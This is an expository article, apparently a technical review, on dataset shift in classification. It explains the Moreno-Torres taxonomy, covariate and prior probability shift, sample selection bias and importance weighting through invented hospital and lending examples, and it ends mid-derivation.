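# Dataset shift and the loss of clean accuracy: the taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues and what has been found since

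## Training data, deployment data and clean accuracy

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. A classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, usually becomes less accurate when the data change, even if nobody is trying to cause errors.

The term "dataset shift" comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), in which Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues applied it to any case where the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and use. The book grew out of a workshop at the 2006 NIPS machine-learning conference. The editors pointed out that textbook methods assume the two distributions are identical. Their preface gives the example of an email filter that took years to develop and then has to handle kinds of spam that did not exist when the work began.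 Other researchers had been studying the same problem under names such as "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points". Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, recommended "dataset shift" as the common name and sorted the changes into covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift and a category for all other shifts.

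As a running example, suppose hospital A builds a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and hospital B installs it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of transfer in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored their neural networks by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network they trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York reached 0.802 on new patients from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on patients from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels were much more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the NIH (1.2%).

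### Distributions and the two ways to factor them

In the X-ray example, the input x is the image and the label y is the presence or absence of pneumonia. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two. It determines the marginal distributions P(x), which is how often each kind of image occurs whether or not the patient has pneumonia, and P(y), which is how common pneumonia is. The conditional distribution P(y|x) gives the probability of pneumonia for a given image, and P(x|y) gives the probability of an image for a given label.

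Some invented figures make this concrete. Suppose that X-rays come in only three kinds, clear, hazy and dense, and that hospital A examines 1,000 patients. Of 600 with clear images, 30 have pneumonia; of 200 with hazy images, 80 do; of 200 with dense images, 180 do. Then P(dense) is 0.20 and P(pneumonia) is 0.29. P(pneumonia | dense) is 180/200, or 0.90, while P(dense | pneumonia) is 180/290, or about 0.62. The joint probability of a dense image together with pneumonia is 0.18, and there are two routes to it: 0.90 × 0.20, or 0.62 × 0.29. In general,

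P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y).

Both factorisations hold for every joint distribution. The first separates the mix of images arriving at the hospital from the link between image and diagnosis, while the second separates how common the disease is from how it looks on film. A shift that changes one factor in the first form may well change both in the second, so the choice of form matters when distributions shift.

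### Expected error and the Bayes-optimal classifier

A classifier is a function f that returns a label f(x) for each input x. The 0-1 loss is 0 when f(x) equals the true label and 1 when it does not. Its average over a distribution is the expected error, R(f), which is the probability of a wrong label. Accuracy is 1 − R(f). Expected error depends on the distribution, so the same classifier can have one error in hospital A, R_A(f), and another in hospital B, R_B(f).

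Every distribution has a lowest possible error, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) derives as follows. The expected error is the average, over inputs x, of the probability of being wrong at x. Because f's label for one input does not restrict its label for another, the error can be minimised at each x separately by choosing the label with the highest P(y|x). This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. Its error, R*, is the average over x of 1 − max P(y|x), with the maximum taken over labels.

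Even the best possible rule can make many errors. The textbook's example is guessing the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. The best rule is "male" up to eight rings and "female" from nine, but it is often wrong because males and females have similar numbers of rings. In hospital A, the best rule is to call only the dense images pneumonia. It misses 30 patients with clear images and 80 with hazy ones, and raises 20 false alarms among the dense ones. That makes 130 errors in 1,000, an accuracy of 87%. More training data would not help, because the errors come from patients whose images look alike but whose health differs. Another input, such as a blood test, might help.

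In practice, engineers work from a sample and never know P(y|x) itself, so a learned classifier at best approximates the optimal rule for the distribution that the sample came from.

### When test accuracy predicts accuracy in use

The usual check is to hold back part of the data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", the split into a training part and a test part. There is a theorem behind the trick. Fix a classifier f and draw n test cases independently from a distribution D, without reference to the training data. Each case is then like the toss of a coin that comes up "error" with probability R_D(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded random quantities, limits how far the observed error rate can stray. With probability at least 1 − α,

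|test error − R_D(f)| ≤ √( ln(2/α) / 2n ).

For 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 1.4 percentage points. It does not depend on the number of parameters in the model or on the training method. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out this bound, which requires only that the test cases be independent draws from D and independent of the training set.

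But D is the distribution that produced the test set. If the test patients came from hospital A, the theorem concerns R_A(f), and testing ten times as many patients from hospital A would give a more precise estimate of R_A(f) but no more information about R_B(f). A clinic that X-rayed only patients with hazy lungs would get 60% accuracy from the same 87% classifier, even though a hazy image means the same thing there. Zech and colleagues state the premise that test results carry over only if the test set reflects the data the model will be used on elsewhere.

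Not every disappointing result on new data is a shift, though. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for a well-known image-recognition benchmark, on which existing models did much worse than on the old one. Its analysis splits the difference into three parts:

- an adaptivity gap, which arises if researchers have consulted the old test set so often that their models have come to suit it;
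- a distribution gap, the difference between the model's expected errors on the old and the new distribution;
- a generalisation gap, the sampling noise in the new test set.

Only the distribution gap is an effect of dataset shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sampling noise is small when the new test set is large. The adaptivity gap is harder to rule out because it violates the theorem's condition that the test cases be independent of the choice of classifier.

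### A fall in accuracy and a gap to the new optimum

People who say that a shift has "hurt" a classifier may mean either of two things. One is the fall in accuracy from training to deployment, R_B(f) − R_A(f). The other is the gap in hospital B between the old classifier and the best one for that hospital, R_B(f) − R*_B. A little algebra connects them:

fall = (R*_B − R*_A) + (gap in B − gap in A).

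The first bracket is the change in how hard the problem is for the best possible classifier. It can be positive or negative, so it can cause a fall in accuracy on its own or completely hide a gap. The invented hospitals show both cases. The table adds a hospital C and gives patients per 1,000, with the number who have pneumonia in brackets.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
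| Clear images | 600 (30) | 300 (15) | 800 (40) |
| Hazy images | 200 (80) | 500 (200) | 100 (80) |
| Dense images | 200 (180) | 200 (180) | 100 (90) |
| Accuracy of A's classifier | 87% | 76.5% | 87% |
| Best possible accuracy | 87% | 76.5% | 93% |

Hospital B receives many more hazy images, and each kind of image is as likely to show pneumonia as it was in hospital A. Accuracy falls by 10.5 points, but the gap is zero because A's rule is still the best one, and retraining on B's own patients would gain nothing. Hospital C sends its heart-failure patients, whose lungs can also look hazy, to another clinic, so most hazy images there do show pneumonia. The old classifier keeps its 87% accuracy, so accuracy alone would not reveal a problem, but a rule that called hazy images pneumonia would reach 93%.

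Something close to both cases occurs in real data. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) used one clinical trial to develop a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, motor score and pupil reaction. They then applied it to 14 other studies. The model's c-statistic, which for a model of this kind equals the AUC, was 0.71 in the original trial. In the SLIN study it fell to 0.68, and it was still 0.68 when they refitted the model to the SLIN patients. Those patients resembled one another more, so any model would have had more trouble telling them apart. In the HIT I study the old model scored 0.72, slightly better than in the original trial, but the refitted one scored 0.79. The HIT I patients were more varied, which ought to have made the task easier, and this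 hid the fact that the old coefficients were wrong.

The refitted model is a stand-in for the optimum, because nobody can compute R* for real patients. It uses the same three predictors in the same formula, and Nieboer and colleagues scored it on the patients to whom they had fitted it, which makes its performance look slightly better than it is. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of image-classification benchmarks, uses networks trained from scratch on the deployment distribution as its stand-in. Retraining only the last layer of the old networks on deployment data recovered part of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stayed below both the original figure and that of the networks trained from scratch.

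A fall and a gap often occur together, and published figures are sometimes enough to separate them roughly. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on a new component for neural networks, includes a chest X-ray classifier trained on children in Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy dropped from 97.9% to 79.5%, with an AUC of 0.949 on the outside images. The classifier still caught 99.4% of pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the images without pneumonia. These rates imply that about half of the outside images showed pneumonia. With classes that balanced, an AUC of 0.949 means that some other threshold on the same scores would give an accuracy of about 84% or more. So at least four or five points of the 18-point fall were a gap, which the new hospitals could have closed by changing the threshold. It is unknown how much of the rest they could have recovered by retraining.

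Accuracy can rise while a model gets worse at its task. When Zech and colleagues moved their NIH-trained network to Mount Sinai, its AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695, but its accuracy rose from 25.5% to 47.6%. (Both accuracies are low because the team set the threshold separately for each test set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, which also produced many false alarms.) Accuracy is the average of the success rates on sick and healthy patients, weighted by the share of each. The rate on sick patients stayed at 95% by design and the rate on healthy patients fell from 24.7% to 21.2%, but overall accuracy rose because Mount Sinai had a much larger share of sick patients. AUC can also rise, though less often. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found that intensive-care models lost 0.037 of AUC on average at new hospitals, but that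 5.5% of the models gained more than 0.05.

Another way to divide a fall in accuracy is by the factors of the joint distribution. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes the standard version, which changes P(x) first, then P(y|x), and records the change in performance at each step. For hospital B, the change in P(x) accounts for all 10.5 points. For hospital C, the new mix of images alone would raise accuracy by four points, and the new meaning of haze then lowers it by four. Neither number is the six-point gap. The division shows which part of the distribution changed, but not how much accuracy a better classifier could recover.

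That last quantity helps determine whether retraining is worth the money. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the terms epistemic error, which a better model could remove, and aleatoric error, which no model could remove. If a hospital's accuracy has fallen but there is no gap for a better model to close, the hospital has to find more informative inputs or accept the lower accuracy.

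### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

All the accuracies so far are clean accuracies, meaning the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly when nobody has altered them to cause errors. An adversarial perturbation is a change d that an attacker adds to an input x to make the classifier err. The size of d, measured by a stated norm, is at most ε. Under the maximum norm, for instance, no pixel of the X-ray may change by more than ε. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst change within that limit. Since d = 0 is within the limit, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same distribution.

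Robust accuracy, like clean accuracy, is defined for a particular data distribution. The pneumonia classifier has a clean and a robust accuracy in each of hospitals A and B. Within a hospital, the clean accuracy is at least as high as the robust accuracy. Otherwise, a high value for one of the four does not guarantee a high value for any other.

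## How Moreno-Torres and colleagues classified dataset shift

The taxonomy grew out of a model that Moreno-Torres (2013) describes in his doctoral thesis, *Dataset Shift in Classification*. The model diagnosed prostate cancer from one laboratory's data but did far worse on data from another. When he searched the literature for help, he found a few groups working separately, with no common vocabulary.

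Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their 2012 paper to supply one. Researchers had studied covariate shift more than any other type, yet they disagreed about what it was:

- Shimodaira, who introduced the term in 2000, asked only that the density of the inputs differ between the observed data and the data for prediction.
- Yamazaki and colleagues, in 2007, added that P(y|x) stays the same.
- Cieslak and Chawla, in 2009, wrote that covariate shift has occurred when P(y|x) differs between two times, which is close to the opposite. Chawla later co-wrote the 2012 paper.

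Definitions varied even within one research group. In *Discriminative Learning for Differing Training and Test Distributions*, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer first let the training distribution "differ arbitrarily from the test distribution", which would cover every dataset shift, but elsewhere in the paper they added that P(y|x) is the same in both. Two years later, in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (2009), they changed the wording to an "input distribution" that may differ arbitrarily.

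Moreno-Torres and colleagues adopted the definition in Amos Storkey's opening chapter of the 2009 book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. Of the six forms of shift Storkey described, the 2012 paper keeps covariate shift and prior probability shift as categories and treats sample selection bias as a cause. The thesis also lists the other three (imbalanced data, changes in measurement, and changes in the mix of subgroups within a class) as causes. The team added a category that the book lacked, which most researchers called "concept drift", and renamed it "concept shift" to match the other terms.

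### Problems where inputs cause labels, and the reverse

Before defining the categories, Moreno-Torres and colleagues divided classification problems by the direction of cause and effect. They took the division from Fawcett and Flach's *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (2005). An ROC curve plots a classifier's true alarm rate against its false alarm rate as the threshold varies. Its supporters valued it partly because it was supposed to stay the same when one class became more common. Webb and Ting objected with a toy problem about a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and the diary is free. If the golfer starts playing more often, the weather or the diary has changed, and the two rates will probably change too.

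Fawcett and Flach accepted the objection for problems like this one, where the inputs cause the label, which they wrote as X→Y. But in other problems the label causes the inputs (Y→X), as when an infection causes fever, coughing and weakness. During an epidemic more people are infected, but unless the organism mutates, an infected person is as likely to have a fever as before. P(y) changes but P(x|y) doesn't, so the ROC curve stays the same.

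Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit-card fraud as an example of an X→Y problem, because they take the user's behaviour to determine whether there is fraud. Their example of a Y→X problem is medical diagnosis, where the disease determines the symptoms. They write the joint distribution as the probability of the effect given the cause times the probability of the cause, which is P(y|x) P(x) for X→Y problems and P(x|y) P(y) for Y→X problems.

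Both factorisations are always valid, but a change in a cause need not alter how it produces its effect. Storkey illustrates this with a ban on smoking in public. The ban changes how much people smoke, but a person with given smoking habits has the same risk of lung cancer as before. So P(x) can change without changing P(y|x), but it would normally change both P(y) and P(x|y).

The causal direction is not always obvious. Fawcett and Flach put mobile-phone fraud in the Y→X group because they thought of the calls as coming from two populations, legitimate users and fraudsters. It is hard to see why card fraud should be X→Y instead.

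### The four categories

With the direction settled, the definitions follow from asking which of the two factors changes.

| Category | Kind of problem | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X→Y | P(x) | P(y\|x) |
| Prior probability shift | Y→X | P(y) | P(x\|y) |
| Concept shift | X→Y | P(y\|x) | P(x) |
| Concept shift | Y→X | P(x\|y) | P(y) |
| Other shifts | X→Y | P(x) and P(y\|x) | neither factor |
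| Other shifts | Y→X | P(y) and P(x\|y) | neither factor |

If the joint distribution changes, at least one of its factors must change, so every dataset shift falls into exactly one row for its kind of problem. The paper illustrates the first three categories with small numerical examples.

The definitions include the direction of cause, which can decide the category. In the invented X-ray example, hospital B received more hazy images than hospital A, and each kind of image was equally likely to mean pneumonia at both hospitals. In an X→Y problem, that would be covariate shift. But Moreno-Torres and colleagues count medical diagnosis as Y→X. From A to B, P(pneumonia) rises from 29% to 39.5% and P(hazy | pneumonia) from 28% to 51%. Because both change, the 2012 definitions, read literally, place the shift among "other shifts".

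That would be a problem for hospital B, because Moreno-Torres and colleagues write that such shifts are "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They say the literature usually ignores these shifts because they are so hard and because they are rarer than the others. They give no count to show that the shifts are rarer and no proof that they are impossible to solve. In their closing remarks, they also expect spammers and fraudsters to produce general dataset shift and warn of arbitrary changes when a model moves to another continent, which makes these shifts look less rare.

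If both factors can change in any way at all, the training data give no certain information about deployment, but a few labels from deployment can help. For the prostate-cancer problem, Moreno-Torres and other colleagues used genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution, to look for a transformation of the second laboratory's data. They scored each candidate by the old classifier's accuracy on the transformed cases whose labels they knew. With the best transformation, the classifier did as well on the second laboratory's data as on the first's. Researchers can use this method without knowing which factor has changed.

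### Sample selection bias

Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the categories of shift from their causes. Some earlier researchers had used "sample selection bias" as a synonym for covariate shift. The 2012 paper treats it as a flaw in data collection that may produce covariate shift, another kind of shift, or none.

To describe the flaw, let s be 1 if a case enters the training data and 0 if it does not. If P(x, y) is the distribution in the whole population, where the classifier will work, the training distribution is

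P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) P(x, y) / P(s = 1).

The numerator multiplies each case's probability in the population by its chance of selection. The denominator, the overall share of cases selected, makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Storkey's chapter and the 2012 paper leave out the denominator, but Zadrozny (2004) includes it in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*.

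Credit scoring is a useful example because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans, half of them on low incomes. If they all got loans, 30% of the low-income applicants and 10% of the high-income applicants would default. The lender wants a classifier that predicts default (y) from income (x) for all applicants. The invented figures below show what the lender's training data would look like under each of the four kinds of selection.

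| What s depends on | Cases | Share on low income | Default rate, low income | Default rate, high income | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 2,000 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| x only | 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| y only | 800 | 59% | 63% | 31% | 50% |
| x and y | 1,000 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

**Selection is independent of x and y** if, for example, the lender approves half the applicants by lottery. Apart from chance variation, the training data then have the same distribution as the population, so there is no dataset shift. Statisticians call this case "missing completely at random".

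In **selection by x**, the lender looks only at income and approves 20% of low-income and 80% of high-income applicants. Low-income applicants become scarce in the training data, but their default rate is still 30%. P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not, as in covariate shift. Statisticians call this "missing at random", which is misleading because selection is random only among people with the same x.

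**Selection by y.** The lender approves everyone, waits to see who defaults, and keeps every defaulter's file but only a quarter of the others. Modellers often do something like this deliberately to save computation when one class is rare. Three quarters of defaulters have low incomes before and after the selection, and the income mix among those who repay doesn't change either. The selection therefore changes P(y) but not P(x|y), as in prior probability shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues present this case as their own addition, "for completeness", but Zadrozny had already listed it with the other three.

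Selection can also depend on both x and y, a case called "missing not at random". Suppose the lender approves as many people from each income group as it did when looking only at income, but now interviews the low-income applicants and rejects those who seem unlikely to repay. The interviewers judge this well, and only 10% of the low-income borrowers default. A classifier trained on these records would learn that income makes no difference. This kind of selection can produce covariate shift, prior probability shift, concept shift or a combination. In this example, both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed. If the lender had approved equal numbers from the two income groups, P(x) would have stayed the same, leaving only concept shift.

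The mechanism also determines what the lender can do about the bias. When selection depends only on x, the lender can estimate P(s = 1 | x) from all application forms, including rejected ones, and then give more weight to the kinds of borrower it rarely approved. This fails if a fixed rule rejects everyone with a low income, because the lender then has no low-income borrowers to weight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this "censorship" and suggest treating it as missing not at random.

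When selection depends on both x and y, Zadrozny argues that a modeller cannot learn the right classifier without the variables that controlled the selection, for rejected cases as well as accepted ones. For the lender, these would be the interview scores. If the scores explain every decision, adding them to x makes selection depend only on x again. Cieslak and Chawla based their experiments in *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance* on the same relationship. They removed the test cases with the highest values of some feature, and counted the data as missing at random if the feature stayed visible and missing not at random if they hid it.

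The economist James Heckman proposed a correction for the harder case in 1979. It uses one linear model to predict selection and another to predict the outcome, and allows their errors to be correlated. The first model produces a correction term for each observation, which becomes an extra input to the second. Heckman proved that this removes the bias if both relationships really are linear and the errors are normally distributed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn that the method has little power when both models use the same features, so it too needs a separate predictor of selection.

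Selection cannot produce every covariate shift. It only removes cases from a population, so every kind of input in the training data must also occur in deployment. It also cannot make any case more than 1/P(s = 1) times as common as it was. If a lender trains on applicants of all ages and then opens a branch that serves only pensioners, P(x) changes, but no selection from the pensioners could have produced the training data. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore conclude that a method for correcting covariate shift should also correct selection by x, but that a method for correcting selection by x may not correct every covariate shift.

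The thesis also reports an attempt to measure how much each mechanism reduces accuracy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues took nine standard data sets and discarded training cases according to x, y or both. A decision tree trained on all the cases classified 77.3% of test cases correctly. With only 10–20% of the training cases kept, accuracy fell to 61.3% for selection by x, 60.8% for selection by y and 58.2% for selection by both. But a classifier trained on so few cases would lose accuracy even if the selection were random. The published comparison has no random subsets of the same size, so it does not show how much of the loss came from bias.

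### Non-stationary environments

The other main cause of dataset shift in the 2012 paper is a difference in time or place between training and deployment. A classifier trained on satellite images from one season may meet a different season or terrain, and a direct-mail company may find different customers in the next city. The paper also includes adversaries in this category, such as spammers who adapt to a filter.

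The type of shift depends on the type of problem. In X→Y problems, Moreno-Torres and colleagues expect covariate shift if the environment changes P(x) and concept shift if it changes P(y|x). In Y→X problems, a change in P(y) gives prior probability shift and a change in P(x|y) gives concept shift. In Fawcett and Flach's infection example, an epidemic changes P(y), while a mutation can change P(x|y).

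Real changes may not fit the 2012 taxonomy neatly. Fawcett and Flach point out that phone fraudsters come in several types, each with its own calling habits. If fraud increases mainly because one type becomes more active, P(y) rises and P(x|y) also changes, although no individual fraudster behaves differently. This is one of the supposedly impossible shifts in the taxonomy.

### The slip in the closing summary

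The closing summary of the 2012 paper differs from the definitions in its body. Under Definition 3, prior probability shift means that P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same, but in the summary it is P(y|x) that stays the same. Moreno-Torres gives the correct definition early in his thesis and repeats the error a few pages later. The summary also uses "dataset shift" only for shifts outside the other three categories, although Definition 1 applies it to any difference between the joint distributions. For concept shift in Y→X problems, the summary omits the condition that P(y) stays fixed.

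Bayes' rule shows why the two versions of prior probability shift differ. For two classes, it gives

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

Under Definition 3, the first ratio on the right stays the same and the second changes, so the left-hand side must change for every input that can occur in both classes. When P(y) changes, P(x|y) and P(y|x) can both stay fixed only if no input occurs in both classes, which means that x determines the label.

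The summary's version is a kind of covariate shift. P(y) is the average of P(y|x) over the inputs, so when P(y|x) is fixed, P(y) can change only if P(x) does. Hospital B is an example.

The two versions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose an epidemic doubles the share of hospital A's patients with pneumonia, from 29% to 58%, but doesn't change how sick or healthy lungs look on film. Of every 1,000 patients, 160 then have hazy images and pneumonia, and about 71 have hazy images without it. P(pneumonia | hazy) has risen from 40% to 69%, so the hospital should start classifying hazy images as pneumonia. Someone who relied on the closing summary would assume that the probability was still 40% and leave the classifier unchanged.

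## Covariate shift: the inputs change and the labelling rule does not

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(x) but not in P(y|x), and they restrict it to X→Y problems. The results below don't depend on that restriction, so they also apply to the invented hospitals A and B.

### How a change of inputs changes the error

Let e(x) be the probability that a classifier f mislabels an input x:

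e(x) = 1 − P(y = f(x) | x).

Neither f nor P(y|x) changes, so e(x) is the same before and after the shift. The expected error is the average of e(x) over the inputs. If p_A is the density of the inputs in training and p_B their density in deployment, then

R_B(f) − R_A(f) = ∫ [p_B(x) − p_A(x)] e(x) dx.

With three kinds of X-ray, the integral is a sum of three terms. Hospital A's classifier is wrong on 5% of clear images, 40% of hazy ones and 10% of dense ones. From A to B, the share of clear images falls by 0.3, the share of hazy images rises by 0.3 and the share of dense images stays the same. The error therefore rises by 0.3 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.105, which is the 10.5-point fall in accuracy found earlier.

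The differences in density always add up to zero, so a covariate shift of any size leaves accuracy unchanged if the classifier is equally accurate on all inputs. Accuracy falls only when the new inputs come disproportionately from regions where e(x) is high, and it rises when they come disproportionately from regions where e(x) is low. For example, a classifier moved from hospital B to hospital A would gain 10.5 points of accuracy.

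The size of a shift is therefore a poor guide to its harm unless one also knows something about e(x). Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026) try to supply this information in *TRACE*, a method for deciding whether to replace a deployed model. As one step, they bound the change in a fixed model's expected loss by L × W. L is the model's sensitivity, the fastest rate at which its loss for a given label changes with the input. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the training inputs would have to move to match the deployment distribution.

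The bound as stated is incomplete because label probabilities also vary with the input. A classifier that called every X-ray healthy would have a sensitivity of zero, so under the bound its error should not change, but it would rise from 29% in hospital A to 39.5% in hospital B. The bound holds only if L also accounts for how fast P(y|x) varies with x.

### Three causes of lost accuracy

The error at x has two parts. The first is e*(x) = 1 − max P(y|x), which even the Bayes-optimal classifier cannot avoid. The second is the excess, g(x) = e(x) − e*(x), which is zero wherever f picks the most probable label. The integral splits in the same way:

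R_B(f) − R_A(f) = ∫ (p_B − p_A) e* dx + ∫ (p_B − p_A) g dx.

The first integral is positive when inherently ambiguous inputs are more common in deployment than in training. Hospital B shows only this effect, because A's rule is still the best one there and g is therefore zero everywhere.

The second integral is positive when inputs that the model fits badly are more common in deployment than in training. Models tend to fit rare inputs badly because a learning algorithm lowers its average loss most by fitting the inputs it sees most often. In simulations for *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, Bayram and Ahmed (2023) drew 20,000 training points from a standard Gaussian distribution, then moved or reshaped the distribution for deployment while leaving P(y|x) unchanged. The models they tested did best where the training data were dense.

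In two dimensions, random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the most robust method, and their scores fell by only 0.1% to 2.08%. In four dimensions, most falls exceeded 25%, which Bayram and Ahmed attribute mainly to the complexity of the labelling rules. A calculation supports this explanation for one of these rules, in which P(y=1|x) is a sine wave that rises and falls several times across the data. The best possible accuracy on that problem is about 82% both before and after the means change, so a large fall would have to come from poor fit.

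The third cause, inputs that never occur in training, is a special case of the second integral. Where p_A(x) = 0, the training data do not constrain g(x), and the error depends on how the model extrapolates. A lender that has only lent to people of working age has no evidence about how its classifier will perform on pensioners. The second and third causes are hard to distinguish in practice, since a finite sample may contain no examples from a region of low but positive density.

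The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. Ambiguous inputs require better measurements. A poor fit may improve with a more flexible model, more training data or the weighting described below. For inputs absent from training, someone has to collect labels or justify an assumption about how the labelling rule extends to them. Estimating how much of a measured loss comes from each cause usually requires some labels from deployment.

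### The 2012 example breaks its own definition

Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a numerical example, with one input and two equally common classes, that is meant to show how covariate shift harms a classifier. In training, class 0 follows a Gaussian distribution with mean −1.5 and class 1 a Gaussian with mean 1.5, both with variance 0.5. In deployment, the two Gaussians that make up P(x) have means −1.5 and 0.5. They state that P(y|x) is unchanged, but their figure shows the optimal boundary moving left.

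That is impossible under covariate shift, because the Bayes-optimal label at each x depends only on P(y|x).

The training distribution determines P(y|x) exactly. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of class 1 are (x + 1.5)² − (x − 1.5)² = 6x, so

P(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−6x)).

The best boundary is 0, which gives 98.3% accuracy in training. If the labelling rule still holds for the new inputs, the best boundary is still 0, but accuracy falls to 94.3% because more inputs now lie close to the boundary, where the label is uncertain. Retraining on the same input cannot recover the four lost points, because the old classifier is already optimal.

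The boundary in the figure is for a different situation, where the right-hand Gaussian still contains only class 1 after it moves. The log-odds then become 4x + 2, and the best boundary moves to −0.5, halfway between the new means. At x = −0.25, the probability of class 1 rises from 18% to 73%. The table gives the accuracy of both boundaries in each situation.

| | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at −0.5 |
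|---|---|---|
| Training | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| New inputs, P(y\|x) unchanged | 94.3% | 88.1% |
| New inputs, P(y\|x) changed to fit the figure | 87.2% | 92.1% |

So the example in the figure is not covariate shift under Definition 2. In an X→Y problem it is one of the "other shifts", because both P(x) and P(y|x) have changed. In a Y→X problem it would be concept shift, because P(x|y) has changed and P(y) has not.

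P(x) is identical in the last two rows, so someone with only unlabelled inputs from deployment could not tell which row applied. If P(y|x) had not changed, copying the figure and moving the boundary would lower accuracy by another six points.

An earlier example in the same paper does satisfy the definition. In that example, P(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/0.2)), and the means of the two Gaussians move from ±2 to ±1. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write that it does not show the harm shift can do, presumably because the decision boundary does not move. But the optimal classifier's accuracy falls from about 99.5% to 93.8%, a bigger loss than in the corrected version of the later example.

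### Correction by importance weights

When a model does fit the new inputs badly, the standard correction is to give some training examples more influence than others. The importance weight of an input is w(x) = p_B(x) / p_A(x). Multiplying and dividing by p_A turns an average over deployment into a weighted average over training:

R_B(f) = ∫ p_B(x) e(x) dx = ∫ w(x) p_A(x) e(x) dx.

Hospital B receives half as many clear images as A, two and a half times as many hazy ones and the same share of dense ones, so the weights are 0.5, 2.5 and 1. Among 1,000 patients in hospital A, the classifier misclassifies 30 clear images, 80 hazy ones and 20 dense ones. The weighted count is 15 + 200 + 20 = 235, an error rate of 23.5%. Hospital B could therefore have predicted its accuracy of 76.5% without any diagnoses of its own.

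Shimodaira's 2000 paper applied the same idea to training. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the parameters θ that make the training labels most probable. Shimodaira's version weights each example's contribution:

maximise Σ w(xᵢ) log P(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).

Weighting the inputs changes which parameters are best only if the model cannot represent the true P(y|x). If it can, one setting of its parameters is best at every x, and therefore under any weighting. The weights then only add noise to the estimate. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, cite Shimodaira's finding that the unweighted estimate is optimal for such a model in large samples.

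A misspecified model cannot represent the true P(y|x), so it must make avoidable errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. Suppose a lender wants to flag applicants who will miss a payment, but its classifier can only apply one age limit and flag everyone below it or everyone above it. These figures are invented:

| | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training records | 50% | 40% | 10% |
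| Share of new applicants | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of missing a payment | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Importance weight | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |

On the training records, the best available rule is to flag the young, which gives an error of 30%. Among the new applicants, its error is 38%. Flagging the old instead gives an error of 38% on the training records and 30% among the new applicants. Weighted training produces this second rule because each old borrower counts as much as 25 young ones, and accuracy among the new applicants rises from 62% to 70%. A more flexible classifier that could flag both groups would do so with or without weights, and its accuracy would be 72% on either population.

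In the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Kanamori and Shimodaira show that ordinary maximum likelihood is heavily biased if the model is too simple, and that weighting removes the bias due to the shift as the sample grows. But weighted estimates tend to vary more when the sample is limited, so weighting helps only if it reduces bias enough to make up for the added variance.

### Estimating the weights

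In practice w(x) is unknown, and the usual methods estimate the ratio directly rather than estimating the two densities separately and dividing. Densities are hard to estimate in high dimensions, and when the denominator is close to zero, a small error in it produces a large error in the weight. The usual methods all need inputs from deployment, but no labels.

Kernel mean matching weights the training inputs so that a very large set of functions of the input have the same averages over the weighted training inputs as over the deployment inputs. A kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs, defines these functions implicitly. Matching only the mean of each raw feature would not be enough, since two distributions can have the same mean and different spreads.

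Direct ratio fitting treats the weight as an adjustable function ŵ(x). Least-squares importance fitting looks for the function with the smallest average squared distance from the true weight over the training inputs. Writing E_A and E_B for averages over training and deployment, and expanding the square, gives

½ E_A[(ŵ − w)²] = ½ E_A[ŵ²] − E_B[ŵ] + a constant.

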